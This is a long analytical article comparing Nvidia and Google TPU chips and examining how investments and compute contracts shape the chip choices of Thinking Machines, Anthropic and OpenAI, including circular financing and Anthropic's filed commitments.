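The table compares each chip's memory, how fast it can read that memory, and its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic. One petaflop is a million billion operations per second. The last column shows how many chips the maker's fastest connections can link into one group. Figures for the 8t and 8i come from heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* and from NAND Research. The other figures come from Nvidia's and Google's published specifications.

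| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed | Chips in a linked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s | 15 petaflops (4-bit), 5 (8-bit) | 72 |
| Ironwood | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 4.6 petaflops (8-bit) | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | 216 GB | 6.5 TB/s | 12.6 petaflops (4-bit) | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | 288 GB | 8.6 TB/s | 10.1 petaflops (4-bit) | 1,152 |

The GB300 beats Ironwood in every column except the last. It has 50% more memory per chip but is less than 10% faster in 8-bit arithmetic. Its biggest advantage is in 4-bit arithmetic, which Google added only with its eighth-generation TPUs. This matters for inference because Thinking Machines released a version of Inkling in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, which cuts the memory the model needs from 2 terabytes to about 600 gigabytes.

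Google announced two more chips on November 9 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). The 8tx is for confidential inference and small training jobs, so it isn't an obvious choice for a frontier lab's main work. Google Cloud says the 8i Max has twice the computing speed and memory bandwidth of the 8i. That works out to about 20 petaflops and 17 terabytes per second, well ahead of the GB300. But by the time customers can rent it, they will probably be comparing it with Nvidia's Vera Rubin.

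The last column can be misleading because nobody trains a large model on one rack. A full group of 8t chips has a peak speed of 121,000 petaflops, about 112 times that of a GB300 rack, but Nvidia's customers can join many racks through the slower data center network. The size of the group matters most when a model's parts have to exchange data so often that the slower network would delay them.

The layout of the connections matters as well as their number. In a GB300 rack, switches let any GPU send data directly to any other. The 8t chips form a three-dimensional grid in which each chip connects to its neighbors, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others. The grid suits calculations in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. It is less suitable for mixture-of-experts models such as Inkling. Each of Inkling's mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts and sends each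 token to six of them, so two tokens that start on the same chip may have to go to opposite sides of the grid.

Google evidently saw this as a problem for inference, because it gave the 8i a different layout. NAND Research reports that data crosses at most seven connections in a full group of 8i chips, compared with 16 in a similar grid. A lab renting Ironwood in April would still have used the grid. It could have reduced the problem by keeping the experts close together, but engineers have to work out that placement again, among other things, when they change chips.

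Peak speeds are also a poor guide to how much useful work a chip does. 智东西 reports that in Google's best result for training Qwen3-8B with TorchTPU, the chips reached 52% of their peak. Qwen3-8B is less than a hundredth the size of Inkling, and larger models can be harder to run efficiently. According to ServeTheHome, not every part of a calculation can use 4-bit numbers, so the highest figures in the table apply to only some of the work.

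Price can outweigh all of this. When SemiAnalysis compared the cost of running models on Ironwood and on Nvidia's B200 and B300, Ironwood delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar, even though the B300 has better specifications. The TPU results came from a large model from Qwen, one of the families Tinker offers, running in 8-bit arithmetic on TorchTPU. The test measured inference, not training, and used software that customers couldn't get in April. Still, the results make it hard to argue that TPUs are unsuited to this kind of model.

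### Could Thinking Machines have built Inkling for TPUs?

The other companies' models available through Tinker come with PyTorch code, so the lab had a good reason to run them on GPUs. Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, so it could have written the training software in JAX and used TPUs from the start. Instead, it trained the model on GB300 NVL72 systems, as Thinking Machines Lab stated when it released Inkling and NVIDIA (2026) repeated the same day.

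Inkling's design would have required new code on any chip. Most of the model's 66 layers attend only to nearby text, while every sixth attends to all of it. The model tracks word order with relative positions, an older method than the one most recent models use, and adds short convolutions, which combine each token with the few before it. Standard kernels don't handle all of these features well, so the engineers had to write or adapt some of their own, and the lab gained less from existing CUDA code than it would have with a conventional model.

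There is little doubt that TPUs can train a frontier model. Google trains its Gemini models on them. Anthropic also trains on them at very large scale, though unlike Google it had to adapt to another company's chip.

The timing better supports the software explanation. Thinking Machines released Inkling on July 15, less than three months after the agreement. It had probably finished most of the training software by April, and training may well have been under way. A lab in that position would not want to change chips. Thinking Machines also had to run Inkling on Tinker beside the borrowed models, and one system for all of them is easier to maintain than two.

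This defense explains the choice for Inkling better than it explains a contract worth billions. By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six operations per parameter for each token it reads. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Inkling, only the parameters active for each token count. Inkling has 41 billion active parameters and read 45 trillion tokens in its main training phase, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If each GPU sustained one petaflop, or 40% of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, the work would take about 3.1 million GPU-hours. A $3 billion contract at $4 per GPU-hour would buy 750 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning, failed runs and smaller experiments would add a lot to Inkling's total, but the lab would still use most of such a contract for Tinker and for later models, whose software it had not yet written.

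Over that much computing, even an expensive move to TPUs could pay for itself. In SemiAnalysis's best case, which applies only to inference, TPUs do 50% more work per dollar than GPUs. At that rate, the lab could get $3 billion worth of GPU computing for $2 billion. The actual saving would surely be smaller, but even 5% would cover the $100 million cost of a hundred engineers working on the move for a year, at a hypothetical $1 million each.

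Rewriting the software would also occupy a hundred engineers, a large part of a young lab's staff, for a year while competitors release better models. That could easily have been reason enough to choose Nvidia in April. It is a weaker reason for staying with Nvidia in 2027, now that TorchTPU is public. But Thinking Machines had already announced its Vera Rubin plan in March, before Google publicly described TorchTPU. Software may explain why the lab started with Nvidia, but such a large plan for the next generation also has to do with its relationship with Nvidia, which is one of its investors.

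## Nvidia as supplier and shareholder of Thinking Machines

Nvidia has owned shares in Thinking Machines since the seed round of July 2025. It invested again in March 2026, six weeks before Google announced its agreement with the lab, so Nvidia's money may have influenced the lab's choice of chip, but it probably didn't decide it. Thinking Machines had already built Tinker on GPUs, and Anthropic, another lab Nvidia has invested in, trains on TPUs. But the March deal made it harder for Thinking Machines to leave Nvidia later.

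### The partnership of March 2026

Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab announced a multiyear partnership on March 10, 2026. Thinking Machines said it would deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, starting in early 2027, to train its models and run its products. The companies would also design training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia made what both companies called a "significant investment" in the lab.

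SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia makes ‘significant’ investment in Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines* (2026) notes that the companies did not specify whether the jointly designed systems would be hardware or software. A "serving system" is usually software that divides users' requests among GPUs, and Nvidia already offers an open-source one called Dynamo. Axios' *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal* (2026) describes the work as optimizing the lab's products for Nvidia's chips. If so, the lab would have to redo much of that work for TPUs.

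A gigawatt of computing costs far more than the lab has ever raised. Reuters' *AI startup Thinking Machines clinches capital and a major chip supply deal* (2026) reports that industry executives have put the price at around $50 billion. That is 25 times the seed round. SiliconANGLE attributes the same figure to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, so both reports may come from a single estimate by the seller. GPUs account for about two-thirds of Huang's figure, or $33 billion. The Next Web (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the chip supply deal is worth tens of billions of dollars, which fits that estimate.

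### Who will own the machines?

Journalists described the lab's obligation differently. Reuters wrote that the lab would "procure" the processors, SiliconANGLE that it would "purchase" the hardware, and Axios that it had "committed to use" a gigawatt of computing. The companies themselves used "deploy," which could mean either owning or renting.

Thinking Machines would need about $33 billion to buy the GPUs itself, more than five times what it was reportedly trying to raise in late 2026. It would have to borrow most of the money. A cloud provider could instead buy the machines and rent them to the lab over several years, for about $8 billion a year at CoreWeave's 2025 revenue per gigawatt. A finance company could also own the chips and lease them to the lab or its cloud provider.

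Some of the machines may go into Google's data centers, since the lab already keeps data there and Google has announced its own Vera Rubin machines. But the April agreement is probably much too small to cover the whole plan, and the lab's contract with Crusoe is even smaller. As of early December 2026, most of the planned gigawatt had no publicly known site.

That is less alarming because the companies' early 2027 target is only for starting deployment, not for having the whole gigawatt ready. If deployment were spread evenly over five years, for example, it would add 200 megawatts a year, which would require about $10 billion of construction and equipment annually at Huang's price. The first installation could be even smaller.

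The companies have not disclosed how much Nvidia invested in March, what valuation it accepted, or whether it paid everything at once. They also have not said who will finance the machines, what the lab owes if it takes less than a gigawatt, or whether the lab may use other companies' chips. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the lab's law firm, announced that it had advised on the partnership and the investment but did not describe the terms of either. Because the terms are undisclosed, the gigawatt could be a firm order or a target the lab can postpone.

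### The funding round of late 2026

Nvidia may soon own more of Thinking Machines. In early September 2026, The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported that the lab was seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) explained that The Information then updated its story to put the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, with about half coming from Nvidia. Accel, a venture capital firm that had invested in the seed round, was in talks to lead. Several other outlets had already repeated the $1 billion figure before the update.

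According to the reporter who broke the story, the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had told its investors about the talks. The firm led the seed round, so it was probably well informed. It also had an interest in making the lab look valuable, since its investors judge it partly by what its holdings are worth.

The round does not appear to have closed. On November 9, Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that the lab was close to securing $5 billion at a valuation of about $45 billion including the new money. No announcement seems to have followed by early December. Realiteti names Accel as the lead investor but does not mention Nvidia, so the evidence for Nvidia's half is still the September account.

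In late 2025, Thinking Machines was seeking up to $5 billion at a higher valuation, at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. Realiteti reports that talks at $50 billion broke off.

On the reported terms, the new round would not give Nvidia control of Thinking Machines, because $2.5 billion at a $45 billion valuation buys less than 6% of the company. Nvidia was also one of the seed investors, who together received about a sixth of the company for $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. The size of Nvidia's March stake is unknown, but unless it was very large, Nvidia could not outvote the other shareholders on which chips to use. Its influence would come from the lab's need for money and chips.

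### Following one dollar back to Nvidia

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. With a cloud provider in the middle, one dollar might travel like this:

1. Nvidia pays an AI lab $1 for new shares.
2. The lab spends 75 cents on renting GPUs from a cloud provider and 25 cents on salaries and other costs.
3. The provider puts 60 of its 75 cents toward the data center and its equipment. The other 15 cents cover electricity, staff and profit.
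4. Two-thirds of the 60 cents, or 40 cents, goes to Nvidia for GPUs.

The two-thirds comes from Huang's estimate, and the other proportions are invented. Nvidia now has 40 cents of revenue that began as its own money. If the chips cost Nvidia 10 cents to make, it has spent $1.10 and received 40 cents, so it has paid 70 cents for shares priced at $1. For Nvidia, this is much like giving the customer a discount in exchange for shares, except that it doesn't reduce Nvidia's reported revenue as an ordinary discount would.

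The result depends on what the lab would have done without the investment. If it would have rented Nvidia's GPUs anyway, Nvidia would have earned the 40 cents without investing, and its dollar bought only a dollar's worth of shares. If the lab would have rented TPUs instead, the investment won Nvidia a sale.

Borrowing can make the effect much larger. Suppose the same dollar helps the lab sign a five-year contract at 75 cents a year. The cloud provider borrows against the contract and builds everything at once. In the same proportions, it spends $3, of which $2 goes to Nvidia. Nvidia has invested $1 and sold $2 worth of chips, but the lab has only enough money for the first year's rent and must get the rest from customers or new investors.

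Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines probably returned to it as chip revenue less directly in the Google agreement. Google was already renting out GB300 machines, so it may have paid Nvidia for some of the lab's GPUs well before April. Rental prices were rising steeply that spring, so Google could probably have found other customers for them. Nvidia therefore had little immediate revenue to gain by steering Thinking Machines toward them. It had more to gain from the lab's later purchases and from keeping a well-known lab from switching to a competing chip.

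### Inflated demand and shared losses

Critics of circular financing argue that it makes demand for Nvidia's chips look stronger than it is. On the day of the March announcement, TBPN Digest's *Nvidia invests in Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) asked whether Nvidia's capital was cycling back to Nvidia. Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) made a similar criticism of Nvidia's stake in OpenAI.

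Nvidia has also invested in labs with even less revenue than Thinking Machines. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, the company of former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The lab has no product, but it said the money would let it expand its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Such a lab's demand for computing power depends on its investors' expectations, including Nvidia's.

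Critics also worry that Nvidia and its customers would suffer losses together. If Thinking Machines ran out of money, Nvidia's shares in it would lose most of their value just as the lab stopped ordering chips. The lab's cloud providers might then rent out their idle machines cheaply, which would compete with Nvidia's new chips.

Guarantees could increase these losses. Nvidia may guarantee a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI data center campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). A guarantee costs Nvidia little while the borrower repays the loan, but Nvidia would have to cover the lenders' losses if the borrower defaulted. Borrowers are most likely to default when demand for computing is falling.

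Nvidia does not appear to have answered these criticisms in connection with Thinking Machines. Its best available defense is that its investments are small compared with its sales. Fortune (2026) reported that, the week after the March announcement, Huang forecast $1 trillion of business from Blackwell and Rubin chips by the end of 2027. That total starts in 2025 and includes the $500 billion he had forecast a year earlier. Nvidia has invested about $30 billion in OpenAI, $10 billion in Anthropic and $3 billion in Meta. Another $3 billion for Thinking Machines would bring the total to $46 billion, so even if all of it came back as chip orders, more than 95% of the forecast business would have to come from other money.

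This defense is incomplete. The $46 billion excludes many of Nvidia's investments, including its March stake in Thinking Machines. The five-year example also shows that borrowing can turn one invested dollar into several dollars of orders. The $250 billion guarantee alone would equal a quarter of Huang's forecast.

Nvidia's investment in Thinking Machines, though, seems too small to fund most of the lab's purchases from Nvidia. The reported $3 billion would cover 6% of a gigawatt of capacity costing $50 billion, or 9% of the GPUs. Nvidia could also make money on the shares alone. The lab's valuation would more than triple between the seed round and the new one, although Nvidia's willingness to supply half the money for the new round presumably helps the lab get that price.

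### Did the investment decide the choice of chip?

The timing gives some support to the idea that Nvidia's investment was tied to the partnership. In March 2026 the lab was reportedly seeking another funding round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab announce long-term AI partnership*. It had also lost several founders. Andrew Tulloch had left for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph, the chief technology officer, and Luke Metz had gone to OpenAI in January. Nvidia could therefore have asked for a lot in return for its money. The same law firm advised the lab on both the partnership and the investment, so the companies probably negotiated them together.

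Thinking Machines had grown from about 30 employees to roughly 120 in a year, and a source close to the company told Axios that it was hiring more people from top AI labs than it was losing to rivals.

Nvidia's other investments suggest that it does not generally forbid the companies it funds from using TPUs. Anthropic is the clearest example. Nvidia also invested $3 billion in Meta in October 2026, while the two companies worked on optimizing Vera Rubin hardware for Meta's Muse models, according to *NVIDIA Bets $3 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026). Meta's engineers had also helped Google develop TorchTPU. However, Anthropic and Meta are both much larger than Thinking Machines and could probably have refused terms that a young lab would accept.

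AMD also makes AI chips and, like Nvidia, invested in the seed round, yet Thinking Machines has announced no large purchase from AMD. Owning some shares evidently wasn't enough to win the lab's business, though AMD's stake may have been small. AMD's software also has fewer users than Nvidia's, which supports the view that the lab chose chips for technical reasons.

Thinking Machines had also largely settled on GPUs before March, since Tinker was already running on them. Nvidia was a shareholder when Tinker launched, so its influence could go back to the seed round. Still, the lab's ties to PyTorch would probably have led it to Nvidia's GPUs regardless of its investors.

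Thinking Machines' plan to run a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems from 2027 probably affected the April agreement more than Nvidia's investment did. Renting TPUs from Google would have meant maintaining a second version of its software for a much smaller amount of computing. GB300 machines let it use nearly the same software until the Vera Rubin systems arrive.

The lab may have wanted the partnership as much for the chips as for the money. Vera Rubin was not yet on sale in March, and larger customers such as OpenAI were also waiting for early systems. An agreement with Nvidia could improve a small lab's chances of getting its chips on time, help that neither Accel nor Andreessen Horowitz could offer.

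Most likely, Thinking Machines first chose Nvidia for its software, and the investment and joint engineering then strengthened that choice. Nvidia's money may have had more effect on the size of the Vera Rubin plan than on the choice of supplier, since a lab with $2 billion in seed funding could hardly have announced a gigawatt of capacity without a wealthy backer. The undisclosed terms could change this assessment. For example, if Nvidia pays its investment in installments as the lab installs Nvidia chips, the lab would lose funding by switching to TPUs, and the investment would tie it to Nvidia much more tightly than an ordinary shareholding does.

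## Anthropic and OpenAI as customers of Google's chips and cloud

Two much larger labs also buy computing power from Google. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had used TPUs for several years before it signed contracts for gigawatts of them. OpenAI became a Google Cloud customer in 2025 and was running ChatGPT on Nvidia GPUs there by April 2026, but it now reportedly plans to buy TPUs. The two cases suggest that a lab can start on GPUs and add TPUs later, and that using a second type of chip is worthwhile mainly for labs that spend far more on computing than Thinking Machines does.

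### From a million TPUs to several gigawatts

Anthropic's *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services* (October 2025) announced that the company would use up to one million TPUs. Anthropic valued the expansion at "tens of billions of dollars" and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity to come online in 2026. Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian attributed the decision to the price and performance that Anthropic's teams had seen with TPUs "for several years." Kurian was praising his own product, but Anthropic already knew what TPUs cost to use when it ordered many more.

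Anthropic could not have paid for those machines out of its revenue, which was running at less than $9 billion a year in November 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, traced roughly $35 billion of debt that paid for the TPU systems, which Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which designs TPUs with Google, conditionally agreed to support much of this financing if Anthropic stops paying. That support probably mattered a great deal to the lenders, who committed much of the money in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue jumped.

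On April 6, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Anthropic's annualized revenue was by then more than $30 billion. Broadcom told US regulators that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. This is in addition to the gigawatt from the October agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. BTW Media puts the whole April agreement at about 5 gigawatts. Broadcom described its 3.5 gigawatts as part of a larger amount, so Google may be supplying the rest directly.

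Google announced its agreement with Thinking Machines 16 days later. By the earlier estimates, a $3 billion contract would supply that lab with about 40 to 125 megawatts. Anthropic had reserved roughly 30 to 90 times as much from Broadcom alone.

### What Anthropic owes for TPUs and Google's cloud

The exact sums became public on October 26, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public. Three of the commitments in it involve Google or its chips. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) lists all three in *AI*. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains the terms of the second and third, and *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) covers the changes Anthropic made to the filing on November 2.

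| Commitment | Amount | Period | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU systems leased through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Anthropic can pay part of the rent in notes |
| Minimum spending with Google | $114.5 billion in October, $121.3 billion in November | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic owes any shortfall |
| Further TPU capacity from Google and others | $125–150 billion (estimate) | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The cost depends on price, delivery and other conditions |

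Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to Google works like a take-or-pay contract. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. It can leave only if Google seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic did not disclose how much of the money is for TPUs. Sean calls the agreement a "hosting deal," so some of it may pay for data center space or other services.

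Broadcom leases Anthropic the chips and lends it money for the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found the terms in contracts attached to Anthropic's IPO filing. When a quarterly payment falls due, Anthropic can give Broadcom a note, which is a promise to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, and Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note would grow to about $1.09 billion after one year and $1.56 billion after five if Anthropic didn't repay it. Notes that Anthropic issues while it is in breach of the agreement carry 13% interest.

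KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips* accurately calls the arrangement a loan, although Anthropic never receives any cash. The $42 billion limit is about a quarter of the $161.2 billion in leases. Anthropic may never need the full amount. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, then priced its share sale at $83 a share on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). At that price, the 956 million shares it was selling would raise about $79 billion before fees.

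These obligations are still large for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue. Spread evenly, the Broadcom leases would cost about $32 billion a year and the Google minimum about $16.5 billion. If Anthropic were paying both in full today, they would take more than 70% of its revenue. The payments will probably build up gradually, since the 3.5 gigawatts start arriving only in 2027, and Anthropic is betting that its revenue will have grown by then.

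### Why the reported totals differ

Journalists who read the October filing came up with very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments, partly because Anthropic had left the totals in its table of obligations blank, as Zinner noticed. Each journalist therefore had to decide what to add up.

Parekh gets a total of "roughly $400 billion" for Google's chips by adding the table's three October figures, using the low estimate for the third ($161.2 billion + $114.5 billion + $125 billion). Parekh counts the whole Google minimum as TPU spending, but notes that the filing doesn't give the TPU share. Only the $161.2 billion is both definitely for TPUs and already under lease.

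정 (2026), in *앤트로픽 "2045년까지 8천억 달러 규모 AI 인프라 계약"*, reports a total of more than $800 billion for all suppliers. The items in that article do add up to about that much:

- $161 billion for the Broadcom leases
- $269.4 billion in minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft
- up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceX
- up to $86 billion for the smaller clouds Nscale and Lambda
- at least $20 billion for AMD chips
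- up to $150 billion for the later TPUs

The sum is about $807 billion, but it combines minimums, maximums and an estimate. Starting in 2027, either side can also cancel the SpaceX contracts, so Anthropic may never owe most of that $120.5 billion.

*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower figure. The first three items on the list add up to $551 billion, so Forlini may have counted little beyond those.

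Both Sean and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, report that the November version of the filing gave a total of $895.4 billion. This is the best figure for what Anthropic has signed, but it leaves out the estimate for the later TPUs, which would bring the total to between $1.02 trillion and $1.05 trillion. Parekh calculated that Google's chips made up about half of Anthropic's commitments. With the November figures, the share is about 40%, or 32% without the later TPUs, assuming that the Broadcom leases had not changed.

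Earlier, in May, Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) relayed a single-source report from The Information that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years. That is $40 billion a year, more than twice the annual minimum in the filing. Zinner concludes that the two figures may not cover the same agreements. The $200 billion could be what Anthropic expected to spend rather than the minimum it committed to, or it could include some of the chips that Anthropic leases through Broadcom.

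The difference affects estimates of how much Google depends on Anthropic. The Information's report implied that Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google's backlog in the spring. The $121.3 billion minimum would be about 21% of the $567.7 billion backlog that Alphabet reported in October, though the true share is higher if Google counts revenue from the Broadcom leases. BTW Media puts the spring backlog at about $2 trillion, which must be wrong, because $200 billion would be only 10% of that.

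### Google as Anthropic's shareholder

Google sells chips to Anthropic and also owns part of it, as Nvidia does with Thinking Machines. Its financing agreements with Anthropic go back to 2023 or 2024. Under one signed in March 2026, Google bought about $10 billion of new shares. BTW Media reports that the valuation was $350 billion, which would make the purchase a little under 3% of the company, in addition to what Google already owned.

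Accounts differ on how much more Google may invest. According to Zinner, Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. BTW Media reports a further $30 billion if Anthropic meets its targets, for a total of $40 billion. Rijo also writes that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. Rijo's figure may include the $10 billion Google has already invested, which could explain the difference. Google had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, and using it would reduce the remaining financing by up to $10 billion.

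Google can't use its shares to make Anthropic buy TPUs. The shares it bought in March carry no votes, and it can't own more than 14.99% of Anthropic unless it waives the limit. After the share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters.

The financing conditions could have more influence. Anthropic can get the additional money only if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its computing contracts with other companies. It says it has exceeded such targets in the past, but the published contracts omit the numbers. If the computing contracts are the ones for TPUs, the conditions attached to them could discourage Anthropic from delaying or reducing its orders.

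Nobody outside the companies knows whether Nvidia attached similar conditions to its March investment in Thinking Machines, but Google's agreement shows that a supplier can impose them even on a lab with Anthropic's bargaining power. Anthropic has some protection that Thinking Machines lacks. Amazon, which makes a competing chip, is also a large shareholder in Anthropic and has promised it up to $15 billion more as it reaches milestones for computing capacity. Google would find it hard to insist on TPUs alone when its rival is also offering the lab money.

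The investment also seems too small to explain Anthropic's spending on Google's chips. The $10 billion that Google paid in March would cover about 8% of the minimum Anthropic owes it. Another $20 billion would raise that to only a quarter, with nothing left for the Broadcom leases. Most of what Anthropic pays has to come from customers, lenders and other investors.

### Why Anthropic uses several makers' chips

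In its April announcement, Anthropic said that using several types of chips lets it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them" and makes its customers less likely to lose service if one type has problems. At the time it was using Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and it still described Amazon as its main cloud provider and training partner. In July it added AMD as a fourth chipmaker, with plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

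The first reason is plausible because AI work is varied. A lab might train models on one chip, answer users on another with faster memory access, and use a third for jobs that can wait until a machine is free. But Anthropic hasn't published which chips it uses for which work, so outsiders can't check how much it gains.

Anthropic probably also needed more chips than any one maker could supply in time. Its annualized revenue more than tripled in just over three months, and it said in April that it was building capacity to keep up with demand. A lab growing that fast has good reason to make its software run on whatever hardware it can get, even if one chip is slightly better at everything.

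Anthropic's lock-in with Google comes mostly from contracts. Its engineers could move much of its work to Trainium or GPUs, but it would still owe Google at least $121.3 billion. Being able to use several kinds of chips helps Anthropic mainly before it signs a contract, when it can compare offers from several chipmakers and credibly threaten to choose another one. Thinking Machines is locked in mainly to its chipmaker, because many clouds can run its software but only Nvidia makes the chips it was written for.

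### OpenAI's move toward TPUs

OpenAI has been less consistent about Google's chips. According to Parekh, it began renting TPUs through Google Cloud in 2025. A new deal with Nvidia followed, and OpenAI said it had no current plans to use TPUs. This sequence is consistent with OpenAI using Google to get a better offer from Nvidia, but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may also have tried the chips and decided that moving its software to them wasn't yet worth the effort without TorchTPU.

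By April 2026, OpenAI's known work at Google Cloud was inference on racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Nvidia, which had no reason to mention any TPUs OpenAI might also have been using. Still, OpenAI had far more money and engineers than Thinking Machines and was running a major product on the same kind of machine at the same cloud. That makes it less likely that Thinking Machines chose GPUs only because it was too small to use anything else.

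In late October, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* reported that OpenAI intended to buy TPUs, citing one person familiar with the matter. The financial terms were unknown. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips, The Information reports* (2026) repeated the report, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) described the plan as part of an effort to add computing power quickly. Parekh writes that OpenAI "said" it plans to buy the chips, but according to 财联社's *OpenAI，计划采购谷歌TPU* (2026), both companies declined to comment.

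The best supporting evidence is a job advertisement. Parekh reports that OpenAI was looking for an engineer to lead the work of optimizing its frontier models for TPUs, for both training and inference. Together with the news reports, this suggests that OpenAI is serious about using TPUs, although a company that only wanted leverage in negotiations with Nvidia could easily post the same advertisement. OpenAI may also be a long way from training a frontier model on TPUs, since it was still looking for someone to lead the work.

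The timing also fits the software explanation, since the reports came about a week after Google released TorchTPU's code. OpenAI surely started considering the purchase before the release, but it may have had early access to the software.

OpenAI also has people who know TPUs well, including Richard Ho, who leads its chip team and previously worked on TPUs at Google. The team has designed OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom, and OpenAI plans to start using it by the end of 2026. This experience should help OpenAI judge what TPUs can do and how much work it would take to use them, although designing a chip is different from writing a model's software for one.

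### Nvidia's support for OpenAI

OpenAI would be adding TPUs to a very large supply of Nvidia chips. 财联社 reports that in August 2026 Jensen Huang put OpenAI's existing and planned Nvidia capacity at about 12 gigawatts through 2030, possibly growing to 16. Parekh reports that Huang also described a commitment to spend roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers over the same period. For 12 gigawatts, that comes to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is also Huang's price for a complete gigawatt of capacity. GPUs make up only two-thirds of that price, so the $600 billion may cover more than 12 gigawatts of servers, or Huang may have been using the same rough price for servers and complete capacity.

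Nvidia has also backed OpenAI financially. It invested about $30 billion in the company and agreed in August to provide more than $100 billion in credit support, which works much like a loan guarantee, for a data center project in Ohio. That amount is well below the $250 billion guarantee mentioned earlier, though both figures may refer to the same project at different stages.

The Ohio project will use only Nvidia's chips, according to Parekh. Nvidia's support therefore secures its sales at that site, but evidently doesn't stop OpenAI from planning to use TPUs elsewhere. Broadcom's support for Anthropic's leases secures TPU sales in much the same way, since the lenders' money pays for particular machines. Both suppliers use their credit to sell more hardware, but as far as outsiders know, neither lab has promised to buy only from its supplier.

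Like Anthropic's use of TPUs, OpenAI's plan suggests that Nvidia's funding doesn't normally determine which chips a lab uses. But OpenAI is too important a customer for Nvidia to punish, and an informal request from Nvidia might influence Thinking Machines more than a contract influences OpenAI.

### What a second chip costs

The cost of supporting a second chip depends much less on the size of a lab than the savings do. Engineers have to adapt the software to every new model design, whether the model then runs on a thousand chips or a million. A simple formula gives the saving that a lab would need to break even:

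saving needed = yearly cost of the team ÷ (yearly computing bill × share moved to the new chip)

Suppose a permanent team of 100 engineers costs $100 million a year and the lab moves half of its work to a second chip. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $39 billion a year at that rate, so it would break even if the second chip were 0.5% cheaper for the work it moved. If Thinking Machines is spending $1 billion a year with Google, as it would under a three-year, $3 billion contract, it would need a 20% saving.

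A smaller team would improve those odds, because with 20 engineers Thinking Machines would need to save only 4%. TorchTPU makes a small team more realistic than it was in April. But taking even 20 people off other work would hurt a lab of about 120, particularly if they were the ones who knew how to make training run fast.

Large labs also have an advantage in bargaining. If Anthropic's ability to use TPUs leads Amazon or Nvidia to lower its prices by 1%, Anthropic saves money even on work that doesn't run on TPUs. On $39 billion a year, a 1% discount on everything would be worth $390 million, almost four times the cost of the 100 engineers. The same discount would save Thinking Machines $10 million. A small lab is also less likely to get the discount, because a supplier that is short of chips can sell them to someone else.

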